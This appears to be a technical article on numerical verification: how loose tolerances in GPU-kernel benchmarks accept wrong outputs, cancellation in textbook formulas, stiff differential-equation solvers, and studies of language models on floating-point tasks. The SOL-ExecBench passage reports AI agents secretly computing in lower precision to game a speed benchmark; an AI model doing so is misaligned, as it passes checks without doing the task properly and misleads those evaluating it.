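A tolerance is vacuous when it is so large compared with the output that it no longer constrains the answer. In a softmax on inputs like KernelBench's, the largest output is about 1.6 times the average. With 64 entries, a tolerance of 0.01 allows errors of up to 39% of the largest output. Beyond about 160 entries, the tolerance exceeds every output, so an answer of all zeros passes. At 393,216 entries, an error 2,500 times the largest output can pass. Taking the logarithm of the softmax makes errors much easier to detect, because the outputs are then around 10 in size instead of a few millionths. Du and colleagues found 28 faults that the tolerance missed in the softmax, but only 9 in the logarithmic version.

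They also separated the effects of the changes in KernelBench-Verified, a published attempt to strengthen the benchmark. Its four new kinds of input together raised the share of faults caught by 4.0 percentage points, and its stricter tolerance of 0.001 raised it by another 4.5.

A stricter tolerance still leaves many faults undetected. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes a re-examination of 2,638 generated kernels that had already counted as correct. KernelBench's original check passed 93.7% of them, and the stricter version, with a tolerance of 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers, passed 84.6%. But 1,263 of the kernels that passed the stricter version failed a more thorough set of checks, many of which involved no tolerance. For example, one kernel returned "not a number" for an input of a million.

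### Programs that save digits

Arithmetic with fewer digits is faster, so rewarding a model for speed encourages its use. Storing a number in 32-bit form changes it by at most about 0.00000006 of its value. The limit is about 0.0005 for the 16-bit format fp16, and about 0.004 for bf16, which most current AI models use. If a task requires 32-bit arithmetic and the right answer is 1, a program that uses fp16 instead may be off by 0.0005 from a single rounding. KernelBench's original tolerances allowed an error of 0.02 here, so they could not detect the substitution. The current ones allow 0.0002.

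*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) found that models regularly compute in lower precision than a task requires and convert the result back at the end. The benchmark, from the chip maker NVIDIA, contains 235 GPU tasks taken from real AI models. When AI agents optimized the programs, 259 submissions, or 6.4% of the total, did this, making it the most common way of gaming the benchmark. The researchers responded by tightening the tolerances.

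Whether lower precision is cheating depends on what the task requires. *SOL-ExecBench* allows it on some problems that don't need all 32 bits, if the result meets a tight tolerance. *MultiKernelBench* (2025), a similar benchmark for several types of chip, keeps both tolerances at 0.01, partly to allow lower precision. One benchmark may therefore reject a program as a trick while another accepts it as a legitimate optimization.

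### What the accepted errors do to a whole model

In *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested whether small errors in a kernel change an AI model's answers. Such errors might be harmless in practice, because a model chains together many kernels and its final answer is often just a choice among a few options. The researchers took 1,160 published kernels that had passed KernelBench's check at its current tolerances, put them into 13 real models one at a time, and compared each model's answers before and after. One replacement kernel made an image classifier change its label for a picture from sea lion to weasel.

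Of 2,739 such replacements, 55.28% changed at least one answer. But usually few answers changed, and accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of its original value in 94.7% of cases. When a replacement changed at most 1% of the answers, 95.5% of the changes were on inputs where the model's top two options had been within five percentage points of each other, close enough for a tiny error to change the answer.

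Eleven replacements cut accuracy by more than 50 points. In the worst case, the language model Gemma-4-E4B fell from 67.0% to 5.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Wang and colleagues examined a similar case, in which two of three kernels for the model's last layer each lowered accuracy by 59.5 points. On 840 of the 1,000 questions, these kernels produced scores that were infinite or not numbers. Such failures look more like faults that the test inputs never triggered than like small errors building up. If so, a stricter tolerance on the same inputs would not have helped.

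In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of size by adding random errors of up to 0.01 to the output of one calculation at a time. In Gemma-4-12B, errors added after one of the normalization steps changed 73.6% of the answers on MMLU and lowered accuracy by 47 points. Errors of the same size in the last layer changed no answers. The rest of the model amplifies an error in one place, while the same error has no effect in another, so no single tolerance can be safe for both. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have found a universally safe threshold, and they did not test what would happen if benchmarks changed their tolerances.

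Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report a much worse result in *RealisticTritonBench* for kernels that models wrote to fit into existing AI software. Only 47.65% of the kernels that passed all their unit tests preserved the accuracy of the whole model. This figure rests on at most 67 kernels, and Huang and colleagues don't establish how many of the failures came from loose tolerances.

### Deriving a tolerance

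A defensible tolerance is based on the errors a correct program would make. Suppose a tank fills at eᵗ litres per minute, where t is the time in minutes, and drains at 1.7 litres per minute. A program must calculate how much water the tank gains in the first minute. The exact answer is (e − 1) − 1.7 litres, or about 0.01828 litres.

The program divides the minute into 100 steps and uses the trapezoidal rule, which assumes the flow changes linearly within each step. It adds up the inflow and the outflow separately in 32-bit arithmetic, then subtracts one from the other.

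For steps of length h, the trapezoidal rule's expected error is about h²/12 times the change in the flow's slope between start and finish. Here that is 0.01² / 12 × 1.718, or 0.000014 litres.

Because the arithmetic has limited precision, each addition can introduce a relative error of up to 0.00000006. In the worst case, all 100 additions err in the same direction, and the total error is 100 × 0.00000006 times the combined size of everything added. The inflow of 1.718 litres and the outflow of 1.7 litres add up to 3.418 litres, so the error is 100 × 0.00000006 × 3.418, or about 0.00002 litres.

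The conditioning of the problem affects how much rounding errors matter. Here the rounding error depends on the 3.418 litres that went into the calculation, but the answer is only 0.018 litres. The subtraction cancels nearly everything except the errors, which makes them 187 times larger relative to the answer. If the tank drained at 1.6 litres per minute, the gain would be 0.118 litres and the same absolute error would matter far less.

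Together the two errors come to about 0.000034 litres, so 0.00004 litres is a reasonable absolute tolerance. This is only 0.2% of the right answer, so a program that returns zero would fail.

A faulty program might use the flow at the start of each step instead of the trapezoidal rule. It would underestimate the inflow and return 0.0097 litres, little more than half the right answer. The table shows how both programs would fare.

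| Tolerance | Largest error allowed (litres) | Correct program, off by about 0.000014 | Faulty program, off by 0.0086 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy defaults | 0.0000002 | fails | fails |
| Derived above | 0.00004 | passes | fails |
| atol = rtol = 0.01 | 0.01 | passes | passes |

The derivation assumes that the task prescribes the method and the number of steps. If the programmer may choose them, the tolerance should be based on the accuracy the user needs, and the task should state that tolerance. The programmer can then use shorter steps if the program's error exceeds it.

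The worst-case figure is often too pessimistic for long sums, because rounding errors usually go in both directions and partly cancel. The total error therefore tends to grow with the square root of the number of additions. In *Beyond atol and rtol*, Shi (2026) uses this estimate to set tighter limits, but warns that it can fail when the inputs contain many identical values, because the same rounding error repeats. The worst-case figure is safer for the tank's steady outflow, for example, because the program adds the same 0.017 litres at every step.

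*HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that speed up scientific code, builds a similar calculation into its grading. For most number formats, it raises the absolute tolerance to at least

ε × √ℓ × (largest value in the reference output)

where ε is the relative spacing of numbers in the arithmetic used and ℓ is the length of the longest sum. In most formats it also declines to grade a task if ε√ℓ is as large as the relative tolerance, because rounding alone could then fail a correct program. When its developers corrupted correct outputs in 17 different ways, the tolerance accepted at most 7.0% of the wrong ones, and an additional check on the output as a whole brought this down to 3.2%.

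Some benchmarks measure the normal variation instead of calculating it. Lin and colleagues ran their reference programs repeatedly on random inputs and set the absolute tolerance to 1.25 times what those runs required. PDEAgent-Bench, a benchmark of partial differential equations, also calibrates its thresholds. This approach is simpler, but it depends on the calibration inputs resembling the later ones. Shi tried a different published rule, 1.5 times the 95th percentile of earlier errors, and it rejected 31% to 41% of later correct runs.

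### False acceptance against false rejection

Loosening a tolerance lets more wrong programs pass, and tightening it rejects more correct ones. Sometimes no setting avoids both. *MKEvolve* (2026), which describes a system for generating kernels, gives two examples from a language model. For an attention block, an absolute tolerance of 0.001 rejected every correct output, while 0.01 missed two of five planted bugs. For a feed-forward block, 0.01 rejected every correct output, while 0.1 missed two of six bugs. The paper's remedy is to check each intermediate result separately, with a tolerance suited to that step.

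Harsher test inputs cause the same problem. Du and colleagues reconstructed a published recipe that tests kernels on numbers of widely varying size, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times. When large positive and negative numbers nearly cancel, the answer becomes small, and so does the error that a relative tolerance allows, but the rounding error remains large. In two KernelBench tasks, even the official reference program's 32-bit result differs from its own 64-bit result by more than the tolerance, so passing or failing those tasks doesn't show whether a kernel is correct.

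An inaccurate reference can also make a test reject an accurate program. In Shi's example, a kernel returned 0.00146484 where the true value was about 0.00146491. The PyTorch reference, working in bf16, returned 0.0018158, which is 24% off. The test compared the kernel's output with the reference's and failed the kernel. Mostly for this reason, PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24% of runs of correct kernels from Liger, a widely used library.

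Shi's system, numoracle, uses the inputs and the precision of each step to calculate a separate tolerance for every number in the output, and compares the kernel with a 64-bit reference. To see whether well-chosen fixed tolerances could do as well, Shi tuned 400 of them in different ways and tested them on 53 faults planted in Liger. Among those that rejected at most 1% of correct runs in every group of inputs, the best caught 31 faults. Numoracle caught 50 and rejected no correct runs. Any fixed tolerance that caught as many rejected at least 12% of correct runs on ordinary inputs and at least 35% on difficult ones. However, numoracle requires someone to write out the precision of every step, and it returns no verdict on some extreme inputs.

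Some tolerances in SciCode, a benchmark of research problems, are too tight for correct answers, while language models sometimes write tests for their own code that are far too loose. Shi searched the histories of 11 GPU software libraries and estimated that human programmers had loosened tolerances about two and a half times as often as they had tightened them. One likely reason is that a false rejection interrupts someone's work, while a false acceptance goes unnoticed. One test in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, had both tolerances set to 0.5, compared only a small part of the output, and missed a bug that was corrupting results. The developers fixed the bug and cut the tolerance to between 0.005 and 0.01, but a second fault in the same code remained until a later release.

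## Correct formulas that lose digits to rounding

The tank program still returned a usable result after subtracting its outflow from a nearly equal inflow. In worse cases, such a subtraction leaves no correct digits, even if the program copies its formula correctly from a textbook.

### Where the digits go

A computer stores a decimal number much as scientists write one, as a string of digits (the significand) and a power that places the point. Forsythe (1966), in *How Do You Solve a Quadratic Equation?*, explains this with a simplified machine that keeps eight decimal digits, so that −87⅔ becomes −8.7666667 × 10¹. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. Because the number of digits is fixed, the gaps between neighbouring stored numbers grow with their size. The gap is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ just above 1, about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ near 10⁸, and 128 near 10¹⁸.

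Goldberg (1991), in *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic*, shows how rounding can cause a large error in the result of a subtraction, using a machine that keeps only three decimal digits. For a = 1.22, b = 3.34 and c = 2.28, the exact values of b² and 4ac are 11.1556 and 11.1264, so b² − 4ac is 0.0292. The machine rounds the two products to 11.2 and 11.1 and gets 0.1, more than three times the correct answer. The error comes entirely from rounding the products, since the subtraction itself is exact. Those rounding errors are tiny compared with the products but large compared with the difference between them.

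Goldberg calls this catastrophic cancellation. Subtracting two nearly equal numbers that carry no earlier error is harmless, and Goldberg calls that benign. Kahan (2006), in *How Futile are Mindless Assessments of Roundoff in Floating-Point Computation?*, makes the same point by describing cancellation as at worst the "Bearer of Bad Tidings". So a programmer can't find the bad formulas just by looking for minus signs. The log-sum-exp function, common in machine learning, has a standard formula that may subtract nearly equal numbers, yet rounding error analysis shows that it is reliable, according to Higham (2021), in *What Is the Log-Sum-Exp Function?*

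### A quadratic that passes its test

The school formula for ax² + bx + c = 0 is

x = (−b ± √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a

For x² − 10⁸x + 1 = 0, the smaller root is (10⁸ − √(10¹⁶ − 4)) / 2, which is almost exactly 10⁻⁸. The square root is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ below 10⁸. Near 10⁸, 64-bit floating-point numbers are 1.49 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a program rounds the square root to the first one below 10⁸. The subtraction then gives 1.49 × 10⁻⁸ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁸, and halving that gives 7.45 × 10⁻⁹, which is about 25% too small.

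Multiplying the top and bottom of the formula by 10⁸ + √(10¹⁶ − 4) turns it into

x = 2 / (10⁸ + √(10¹⁶ − 4))

which adds the two large numbers instead of subtracting them. The error in the square root now hardly matters, and the program returns 10⁻⁸, correct to about 16 digits. Cook (2018), in *The quadratic formula and low-precision arithmetic*, ran both formulas in Python on the same equation with +10⁸ in the middle, which only flips the signs of the roots, and got these values.

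The rearranged formula is no better in general, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers when computing the larger root. Cook got 134,217,728 for that root, ignoring the sign, when the answer should be 100,000,000. A sound program checks the sign of b and uses the formula that adds rather than subtracts for each root.

Suppose a test uses EvalPlus's default tolerance for decimals and accepts any answer within 0.000001 of the true root. The table compares this test with two versions of a residual check.

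| Answer returned | Relative error | Within 0.000001? | Residual | Residual ÷ size of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.45 × 10⁻⁹ (school formula, small root) | 25% | yes | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 10⁻⁸ (rearranged, small root) | under 10⁻¹⁵ | yes | under 10⁻¹⁵ | under 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 10⁸ (school formula, large root) | 10⁻¹⁶ | yes | 1 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 134,217,728 (rearranged, large root) | 34% | no | 4.6 × 10¹⁵ | 0.15 |

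The absolute tolerance is a hundred times larger than the small root, so the test would accept even zero. NumPy's default tolerances would also accept the inaccurate root, 7.45 × 10⁻⁹. Forsythe concluded from the ways people use quadratics that relative error is the right measure. Even a loose relative tolerance of 1% would reject this root.

A residual check also rejects it, because its residual of 0.25 is far above the limit of 0.001 used in the Rust version of HumanEval's root-finder. But that limit also rejects the very accurate answer for the large root, which has a residual of 1. The problem is worse in the University of Birmingham's *A worked example*, where the coefficient of x is 10⁹. The program returns 0 and −10⁹, and both have a residual of exactly 1, although 0 is worthless as an answer and −10⁹ is as accurate as 64-bit arithmetic allows.

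The last column of the table removes this problem by dividing the residual by |ax²| + |bx| + |c|. The result is the root's backward error, measured as a relative change to the coefficients. To make 7.45 × 10⁻⁹ a true root, at least one coefficient would have to change by 15%, far more than rounding the inputs could explain. James Wilkinson, who developed backward error analysis in the 1950s and 1960s, first used it on the zeros of polynomials, as Higham notes in *What Is Backward Error?*

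### Wrong digits that are not the formula's fault

Forsythe's paper includes another quadratic, x² − 4x + 3.9999999 = 0, where the error comes from bad conditioning instead. Its roots are about 2.000316 and 1.999684, but on the eight-digit machine the school formula returns 2 for both, an error of about 0.0003. The backward error is as small as one could reasonably expect, because 2 is the exact double root of an equation whose coefficients differ from the given ones by less than one unit in the eighth digit.

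An absolute tolerance of 0.000001 therefore accepts a root of one quadratic that is 25% off because of a bad formula, and rejects a root of the other that is 0.02% off because the equation is so sensitive. Checking the backward error correctly rejects the first root and accepts the second.

An algorithm by William Kahan avoids losing these digits by calculating b² − 4ac with 16 digits instead of eight and doing the rest as usual. In Forsythe's example it returns 2.0003163, off by less than one unit in the last digit. Forsythe thought a library routine should be this accurate, since other programs would build on it.

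### A variance below zero

The variance measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its mean. Calculating it from the definition takes two passes through the data, one to find the mean and one to add up the squared distances from it. Textbooks often give a shortcut that needs only one pass:

Σ(x − mean)² = Σx² − (Σx)² / N

For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, this gives 14 − 36/3 = 2, which is correct. Adding 10⁹ to each number doesn't change the spread, so the answer should still be 2. But the squares are now around 10¹⁸, where 64-bit floating-point numbers are 128 apart. Both terms round to 3,000,000,012,000,000,000, so the program returns 0.

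With more data, the shortcut can return a negative variance, which is impossible. In *Comparing three methods of computing standard deviation* (Cook, 2008), a million random numbers between 0 and 1, each with 10⁹ added, had a variance of 0.083226511. The two-pass method got all of these digits right, but the shortcut returned −37,154.734. With 10⁶ added instead, the shortcut was correct to two significant figures.

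Chan, Golub and LeVeque (1983), in *Algorithms for Computing the Sample Variance*, call a negative result "a blessing in disguise" because it at least alerts the programmer. An inaccurate variance of 0.09 would have looked fine. They show that the shortcut's relative error can grow with the square of the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation. For Cook's easier data, that ratio is about 3.5 million. Squaring it and multiplying by the rounding error of a single operation gives a relative error of about 0.001, which fits the two or so correct digits in the result.

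Their remedy that takes the least computation is to subtract one data value from all the others before using the shortcut. If the program picks that value at random from a sample of at least 100, there is a 99% chance that cancellation will then lose no more than about two digits.

### Why tests seldom reach these inputs

For a quadratic with small whole-number coefficients like those in HumanEval's root-finder tests, the two numbers that the quadratic formula subtracts differ by at least about 0.2, unless one root is exactly zero, so the subtraction loses around two of 16 digits. Code that uses the formula would pass a million such tests, and a variance function would just as easily pass tests on short lists of small numbers.

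Drawing random inputs from a wider range can still miss these errors. *Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expressions in Scientific Software* (Nguyen, Sundararajah and Gulzar, 2026) compares several ways of finding inputs that cause large errors in 21 routines, most of them from mathematical libraries. Random search found no relative error above 5 × 10⁻¹¹, so a test suite that relied on those inputs, with a relative tolerance of one part in a billion, would have passed all 21 routines. FPGen, a tool that analyses the program's calculations to find such inputs, found errors of 100% or more in seven of them.

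The bad inputs can lie in an extremely narrow range. *A Mathematics-Guided Approach to Floating-Point Error Detection* (2025) describes a search in which an earlier method, FPCC, tried about 2,860 numbers in one interval and came very close to the bad inputs but found none. Such faults can go unnoticed for years in widely used software. Kahan found errors as large as 4% in MATLAB's base-2 logarithm for numbers very slightly above 1. The fault had persisted through three versions since 1994, and Kahan suspected that the routine was adding ½ to a number very close to −½.

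Comparing independent programs on random inputs has the same weakness. Kahan illustrates this with an invented story about real formulas. Three programs calculate the angle between two stars. Across millions of random tests, they almost always agree to six digits. But for one pair of stars 0.000244 radians apart, the program using the best-known formula returns 0.

Kahan suggests a check that needs no reference answer, which is to rerun the same code with every operation rounded down, then with every operation rounded up. On that pair of stars, the faulty program returned 0.000598 when rounding down and "not a number" when rounding up, while the most stable program's two results agreed to seven digits. The check exposes the fault only if someone runs it on an input that triggers it. Kahan also warns that no such scheme is infallible without an analysis of the formula.

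### Asking language models to find bad inputs

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether language models could find the inputs that expose an error, and whether they could rewrite a formula to remove it. They used Claude Opus 4.8, which came out in May 2026; GPT-OSS (120B); and two smaller models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Phi4 (14B).

For the first task, the researchers translated the 21 routines from C into Python so that the models were less likely to remember known bad inputs. Each search started from random values. The model then proposed new values for some variables while the others stayed fixed. The researchers' software ran the routine in 64-bit and 256-bit arithmetic, took the difference as the error, and showed the model the best result so far. Each search lasted up to an hour.

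The models found a larger error than FPGen on nine routines, FPGen found a larger one on another nine, and the results were close on the remaining three. The models did best on long statistical formulas. For weighted kurtosis, two of them found errors of 67%, while FPGen found only 2 × 10⁻¹². They did worse on simple sums of products, such as the dot product, where FPGen's largest error was about a hundred times theirs. Some of the largest errors the models found are less meaningful than they look. Phi4, for example, produced a relative error of 10¹⁸ in one routine because it found inputs that made the divisor almost zero.

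A 256-bit calculation is a very good reference for a single formula, but it can fail on a long chain of steps. Kahan describes a sequence devised by Jean-Michel Muller whose 80th value is almost exactly 5. Ordinary arithmetic gives 100, and so does any arithmetic with less than about 344 bits of precision.

### Asking them to repair the formula

For the second task, Nguyen and colleagues built 2,037 expressions by substituting formulas from Herbie's benchmark into one another, so the models were unlikely to have seen the resulting expressions in training. Herbie is an established tool that searches for equivalent formulas with less rounding error. For each expression, the researchers sampled between 256 and 2,560 inputs and measured how many of the 53 binary digits were wrong on average. An accuracy of 100% means no digits were wrong. Each model made up to five independent attempts, and then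 up to five more in which it saw its earlier results.

Herbie improved 93.7% of the expressions. At least one of the four models improved 67.2% of them, and the best single model, Opus 4.8, improved 45.5%. On the expressions they improved, Opus 4.8 raised accuracy by an average of 10.2% and Herbie by 11.6%.

The models improved 79 of the 129 expressions that Herbie couldn't improve. One of these contained 1 − cos u, which loses digits when u is small because cos u is then close to 1. Opus 4.8 replaced it with the equivalent 2 sin²(u/2) and cut the average error from 4.5 binary digits to 2.6. Herbie kept the subtraction, approximated other parts of the formula, and increased the error to 15.3 binary digits. For another 489 expressions, Herbie and the models both improved the accuracy, but a model's version was more accurate than Herbie's.

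More seriously, the rewrites often changed what the formula calculates. Nguyen and colleagues first rejected any rewrite that had lost a variable or all of its if-conditions. They then tried to prove algebraically that the old and new formulas were equal, which worked for at most 6.5%, and compared the rest at many inputs. Counting malformed output, 46.3% of Opus 4.8's first-round results and 85.7% of Phi4's failed these checks. Opus 4.8 often reduced a formula with several cases to a single case. Phi4 and GPT-4o mini often produced formulas that no longer worked for some valid inputs.

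Some of these rejections may be mistaken. The numerical comparison treats two results as different if they are more than four floating-point numbers apart, and it rechecks them in higher precision only when the gap is small. Where the original formula has lost most of its digits, a good rewrite should differ from it by far more than that. For example, the school formula and the rearranged one would disagree by 25% on the small root of the quadratic above. But the rejected rewrites averaged 72.3% accuracy, against 92.8% for the accepted ones, so many of them were probably wrong.

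The number of operations in an expression seemed to affect the models' accuracy gains more than the number of variables, which had no consistent effect. The models improved accuracy by 7% on expressions with six variables, which averaged 46 operations, and by 10.3% on those with ten variables, which averaged 40. If-conditions reduced the models' average gain from 9.2% to 7.6% but made almost no difference to Herbie's.

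Long decimal constants caused the most trouble. Of the 277 expressions that contained them, the models improved between 7.9% and 22%, while Herbie improved 88.1%. Language models process a constant in fragments (GPT-OSS split one into 12), and a single wrong digit can cancel the benefit of a good rewrite. In one case, Phi4 changed a threshold of about −1.5 × 10²⁹ to −1.5 × 10⁸⁰. Nguyen and colleagues suggest having a model propose rewrites and a tool such as Herbie check and refine them.

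Recognizing a rounding problem seems to be easier for models than repairing it. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification*, Taldir, Saeed and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 90 short C programs with their inputs and asked which of six kinds of floating-point error would occur. Scores run from 0 to 1 and penalize both missed errors and false alarms. The best recent models scored above 0.90 overall. The average across all 17 models was 0.83 for division by zero but only 0.61 for cancellation, the lowest of the categories reported. The cancellation score slightly understates the models' ability, because the answer key counts every cancellation as an error, and the models tended to report no error when a cancellation did not damage the program's output.

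## Choosing a solver for a differential equation

Rounding and discretization errors usually start tiny. In a differential equation, whether they stay tiny depends largely on the solver, the method that advances the solution from one time step to the next. An unsuitable solver can turn an error of a few millionths into one of fifty trillion, and a short test can miss this growth.

### Explicit and implicit methods

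The coffee example used two solvers. Euler's method is explicit, meaning that the program can calculate each new value directly. Backward Euler is implicit, meaning that the program has to solve an equation for the new value at every step. If the differential equation is y′ = f(t, y) and the step has length h, the formulas are

Euler: new y = old y + h × f(old t, old y)

backward Euler: new y = old y + h × f(new t, new y)

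An explicit step takes little computation. An implicit step takes more, especially when y stands for dozens of quantities at once, but it keeps the program stable. MathWorks' *Ordinary Differential Equations, Stiffness*, a tutorial from the maker of MATLAB, describes the usual approach to implicit steps, Newton's method, which repeatedly solves a system of linear equations until the new values settle.

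Consider the equation

y′ = −1000(y − cos t) − sin t, with y(0) = 1

The equation's exact solution is y = cos t, because the first term is then zero and the remaining term, −sin t, is the slope of cos t. If y differs from cos t, the first term shrinks the gap by a factor of about 22,000 in a hundredth of a unit of time.

Euler's method distorts this pull, multiplying any existing error by 1 − 1000h at each step of length h. This factor is −0.9 for a step of 0.0019 and −1.1 for a step of 0.0021, so errors shrink only if the step is shorter than 0.002. The University of Washington's *Test some numerical methods on a stiff scalar problem* (2019), a course notebook on equations of this form, gives the general rule that the step times the coefficient (here −1000) must lie between −2 and 0.

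### A program that passes after five steps

Suppose a generated program uses Euler's method with a step of 0.0021. Each step adds a new error of about h²/2, or 2.2 millionths, because the slope changes slightly during the step. It also multiplies the old error by −1.1. After each of the first five steps, the error in millionths is

2.2, −0.2, 2.4, −0.5, 2.7

A test that compares the fifth value with the cosine will pass under NumPy's default tolerances, which allow an error of about 10⁻⁵ here. The program would keep passing up to step 22. By step 476, just before t = 1, its error is about 5 × 10¹³.

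Backward Euler divides the existing error by 1 + 1000h at each step, so the error shrinks however long the step is.

| Method | Step | Steps to reach t = 1 | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | 0.0021 | 476 | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Euler | 0.0019 | 526 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Backward Euler | 0.0021 | 476 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Backward Euler | 0.1 | 10 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |

Shortening Euler's step by a tenth improves the result by a factor of 10²⁰. Backward Euler gets four correct decimals in only ten steps.

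The starting value helps to hide the fault. Since y(0) = 1 lies exactly on the cosine curve, the program begins with no error to amplify. The University of Washington notebook shows that a barely stable run looks fine from such a start, but that the trouble is visible when the run starts from 0. If the five-step test of the program above had started from 0, it would have caught the fault, because Euler's method returns 2.61 when the true value is very nearly 1.

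A more accurate explicit method doesn't remove the limit on step size either. The online notes *Stiff ODEs / Implicit Methods* apply RK4, a popular fourth-order method, to a similar equation, also with the coefficient −1000. RK4 gets the long-term behaviour right with a step of 0.002 but blows up with a step of 0.005.

A program that uses an implicit formula can still fail, depending on how it solves the formula. For the coffee, repeatedly substituting a guess into the right-hand side worked because each round multiplied the guess's error by −0.1. Here, with a step of 0.1, each round multiplies the error by −100, so the guesses diverge. Repeated substitution converges only for steps below 0.001, a stricter limit than the one on Euler's method. Newton's method finds the new value for this equation in one round.

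Implicit methods also differ in how strongly they damp errors. The trapezoidal method averages the rates at the two ends of the step and is stable here for any step size. But when the notebook uses it with 80 steps between 0 and 6π, each step multiplies an initial error by −0.983, so a quarter of that error remains at the end. Backward Euler would divide the error by about 237 at every step. For this case, the notebook recommends backward Euler or TR-BDF2, a more accurate method.

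### Stiffness and adaptive solvers

Equations like this one are called stiff. MathWorks defines a problem as stiff if its solution varies slowly but nearby solutions vary rapidly, so the numerical method must take small steps.

Most programs call a library solver that estimates its error as it runs and adjusts the step size to match. Solutions from such an adaptive solver rarely diverge on a stiff equation, because it shortens the step when errors start to grow. The short steps make it slow, which is why the tutorial describes stiffness as "an efficiency issue".

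MathWorks' example is a simple model of a ball of fire whose radius y follows y′ = y² − y³, starting from 0.0001, over 20,000 units of time. The radius hardly grows for the first half of that time, then rises rapidly to about 1 and stays there. MATLAB's explicit solver ode45 meets the requested relative tolerance of 0.0001, but it takes 3,040 steps and evaluates the equation 20,179 times. The implicit solver ode23s takes 99 steps and 412 evaluations.

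The explicit solver takes nearly all of its steps after the flame has stopped growing. Near y = 1, small deviations decay at a rate of 1 per unit of time, and ode45 is stable there only for steps up to about 3.3. The second half of the run lasts 10,000 units, so ode45 needs about 3,000 steps to cover it, even though the solution is flat.

Loosening the tolerance wouldn't save much computation, because stability rather than accuracy determines the step size. *Stable and Scalable Probabilistic Numerical Solvers for Stiff and High-Dimensional ODEs* (2026) calls this behaviour "stability-limited". It suggests an easy check for generated code, running the program at two tolerances. If the number of steps hardly changes, the solver is probably the wrong kind for the problem.

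### Equations that only look stiff

Gaonkar, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SciML Agents*, tested whether language models choose suitable solvers. They built a diagnostic set of equations with huge coefficients that cancel out. For each equation, the model had to explain its reasoning and answer "explicit solver" or "implicit solver". One of the equations is

dy/dt = 50000(cos 2t − 2cos²t + 1)y + sin 2t

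Since cos 2t equals 2cos²t − 1, the bracket is always zero and the equation is just dy/dt = sin 2t, which is not stiff at all. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, saw the 50,000 and chose an implicit solver. On another equation, the coefficient of y was

(t − 5)⁴ − t⁴ + 20t³ − 150t² + 500t − 625

which is also zero for every t. GPT-4.1 tried t = 0 and got 625, having lost the final −625, and again concluded that the equation was stiff.

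The set has three groups, in which the cancellation depends on a trigonometric identity, ordinary algebra, or a function undoing its inverse. The reported percentages are consistent with only about 50 equations in each group. Gaonkar and colleagues tried a plain prompt and a guided one. The guided prompt added an instruction to simplify the coefficients first and a rule of thumb for recognizing stiffness. The table gives the percentage of correct choices with each prompt, plain first.

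| Model | Trigonometric | Inverse function | Algebraic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1 (405B) | 17.4 → 56.5 | 10.9 → 67.3 | 50.0 → 83.3 |
| Llama3.3 (70B) | 54.4 → 82.6 | 74.5 → 90.9 | 81.5 → 92.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.7 → 100 | 76.4 → 100 | 92.6 → 100 |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 89.1 → 97.8 | 96.4 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 54.4 → 89.1 | 89.1 → 98.2 | 77.8 → 79.6 |
| Qwen3 (8B), with reasoning | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

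GPT-4.1 could evidently do the trigonometry but seldom did it without being told to. The small Qwen3 model did it without being told once it was allowed to work through intermediate steps before answering. How recent a model was mattered more than its size, as the 405-billion-parameter Llama3.1 did worse than the later Llama3.3, which is less than a fifth as big.

The right answer to every problem in the set is "explicit", so a model that always gave this answer would score 100%. The set therefore can't detect a model that overlooks real stiffness, which is usually the more serious mistake. Choosing an implicit solver for dy/dt = sin 2t, by contrast, still gives an accurate answer, with some unnecessary work.

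The rule of thumb in the guided prompt is also too simple. It calls an equation stiff when nearby solutions decay at rates well above 1,000 per unit of time, and non-stiff when the rates are below 100. The flame equation would count as non-stiff because its rate is only 1, but it is stiff because the run lasts so long. The cosine equation, with a rate of exactly 1,000, falls between the two categories.

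### ODE-1000

Gaonkar and colleagues' larger benchmark, ODE-1000, requires working code. Each task describes a situation in words, and the model must derive the equation and solve it with `solve_ivp`, a function in the Python library SciPy that offers several explicit and implicit solvers. In one task, a capacitor charged to 10 volts discharges through a resistor with a time constant of 2 seconds, and the program must return the voltage at 200 points in time over the first 10 seconds. The equation is dV/dt = −V/2, which SciPy's default explicit solver, RK45, solves easily.

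GPT-4.1 wrote the tasks, the equations and the example programs. The researchers ran each example program, compared its output with an exact solution from algebra software, and discarded the task if the relative L2 error was above 0.01. They used 900 of the 1,000 remaining tasks for fine-tuning (further training on example tasks) and the other 100 for testing.

A tested program counts as accurate if its relative L2 error is below 0.01. The published accuracy rate covers only the programs that ran, so the last column here multiplies that rate by the share of programs that ran to give the number of accurate programs per 100 tasks.

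| Model | Ran | Accurate, of those that ran | Accurate, per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 93% | 91.40% | 85 |
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | 99% | 94.95% | 94 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27% | 62.96% | 17 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with reasoning | 27% | 70.37% | 19 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned | 97% | 87.63% | 85 |
| Llama-7B, fine-tuned | 100% | 87% | 87 |
| Llama2-7B | 21% | 47.62% | 10 |
| Llama2-7B, fine-tuned | 100% | 87% | 87 |
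| Llama3-8B | 96% | 89.58% | 86 |
| Llama3-8B, fine-tuned | 98% | 94.9% | 93 |

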